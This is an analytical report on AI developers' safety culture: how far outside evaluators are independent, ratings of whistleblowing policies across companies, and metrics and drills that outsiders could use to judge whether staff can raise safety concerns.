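Outside evaluators can find dangers themselves, which matters most when staff are silent, and they don't risk losing a promotion. But they need the company's permission for almost everything they do. In its answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI said that outside testers needed its approval to publish results of pre-release tests. OpenAI also had the final say over what appeared in its own report on the model. It pointed out that METR had published findings after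 such a review and said the cuts did not change its conclusions.

OpenAI said that outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after the company had begun using the model widely in-house. The longest continuous access any evaluator had was a little over two weeks. In that time, an outsider could easily miss a fault that appears only when somebody accidentally leaves software tools connected, unless an engineer mentioned it.

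Companies could remove some of these limits in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has rules for choosing external reviewers of its risk reports and for what they can access. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) found that none of 12 companies had promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

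### What the ratings measure

Two recent ratings of how freely staff can speak up differ sharply for some companies. The December 2025 study scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, one of which was speak-up culture. The summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, published in July, scored nine companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 points, such as anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation.

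| | Speak-up culture in safety framework | Quality of whistleblowing policy (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 5.7 |
| xAI | 75% | 1.0 |
| OpenAI | 25% | 5.4 |

xAI rates three times as good as OpenAI on the first measure but about five times worse on the second, mainly because the companies put their promises in different places. OpenAI bans retaliation in a separate policy, which does not count in a study of safety frameworks. xAI put its promise in the framework but has published no full policy. Neither rating measures what would happen if an employee at either company raised a concern.

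Small judgements also affect the scores. The index gave OpenAI no marks for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy describes a system that lets the compliance team talk to the person who made a report without learning their identity. Full marks for that item would raise OpenAI's total from 5.4 to about 5.6, almost level with Anthropic's.

A company can also have a good document and still behave in ways that discourage staff from raising concerns. Meta scored 4.7, not far behind the leaders, while enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach. The Future of Life Institute noted that this enforcement undermined the company's reasonable score.

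The index does have a separate category for companies' track records, based on known cases, departures and leaks. Its evidence stops at 3 June 2026, so it does not cover the Hugging Face attack or OpenAI's October dismissals. It also depends on what becomes public, so its finding of no retaliation cases, leaks or disputes at the Chinese company DeepSeek is not very reassuring.

The December study warns that documented commitments may differ from practice, and the index says its method may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to measure. Documents still have some value, since an employee can hold a company to a written promise more easily than to a friendly atmosphere. But none of the nine companies in the index scored any points for measuring whether its reporting system works.

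### Five things an outsider could ask for

A regulator, investor or job applicant could learn more from a few figures than from another policy. Large developers should already have some of these figures, because they need records to prepare the quarterly reports to directors that California requires.

| What to ask for | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concerns raised per year | Whether staff use the channels at all | A rise may mean more danger or more trust, and companies may count trivial queries |
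| Time to a reply | Whether anyone is listening | An automatic thank-you takes a second and decides nothing |
| Launches delayed or changed because of a concern | Whether speaking has any effect | A careful company may fix problems early and delay nothing, while another may relabel an ordinary delay |
| Later pay, ratings and promotions of those who spoke | Whether there is an implicit penalty | The groups are small, and people who speak up may differ from those who don't |
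| Anonymous survey results | Whether staff expect to suffer | Frightened people may not answer honestly, and those who left are missing |

Small changes would make some of these figures more useful. A company could report the time until someone with authority to delay the launch had seen the concern, which is harder to fake than the time to a first reply. It could also report the number of concerns per 100 employees, so that outsiders can compare companies of different sizes, and the share of concerns raised anonymously. A high anonymous share might mean that staff trust the channel or that they distrust their managers, so it is best read alongside the survey.

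Career figures can mislead when few people have raised concerns. In the earlier example, a company promoted 50% of suitable engineers who kept quiet and 30% of those who raised concerns. Suppose only 20 people raised concerns and 6 of them were promoted. Even if the company treated everyone equally, there would be about a 6% chance that 6 or fewer of the 20 would be promoted. Chance could therefore make a fair company look as if it punishes people for raising concerns, or give a company that does punish them a plausible excuse. Several years of data, or figures pooled from several companies, would help.

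A company-wide survey average can hide the answers of the staff who work on safety. The index suggests as good practice that at least 70% of staff agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear", though it cites no company that has published such a result. If a company has 1,000 employees and 30 of them test models for danger, all 30 could disagree and the company could still report 97% agreement. An outsider should ask for the safety teams' answers separately, provided the groups are large enough that individuals can't be identified.

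Outsiders have also started to run surveys. AIWI worked with Coventry University to develop one for AI company staff, but says it will not compare or rank employers. That may encourage people to answer honestly, since their answers can't help or harm their own company. It also means job applicants can't use the results to decide which company to avoid.

These measures all depend on records or opinions. An outside assessor could test behaviour more directly by arranging with the board to plant an alarming but harmless result in a test log shortly before a launch. The assessor would measure how long the news took to reach someone who could stop the release. Companies already send staff fake phishing emails for much the same reason. The exercise would work only if run occasionally, because engineers who suspect that an odd result is a drill may not hurry to report it.
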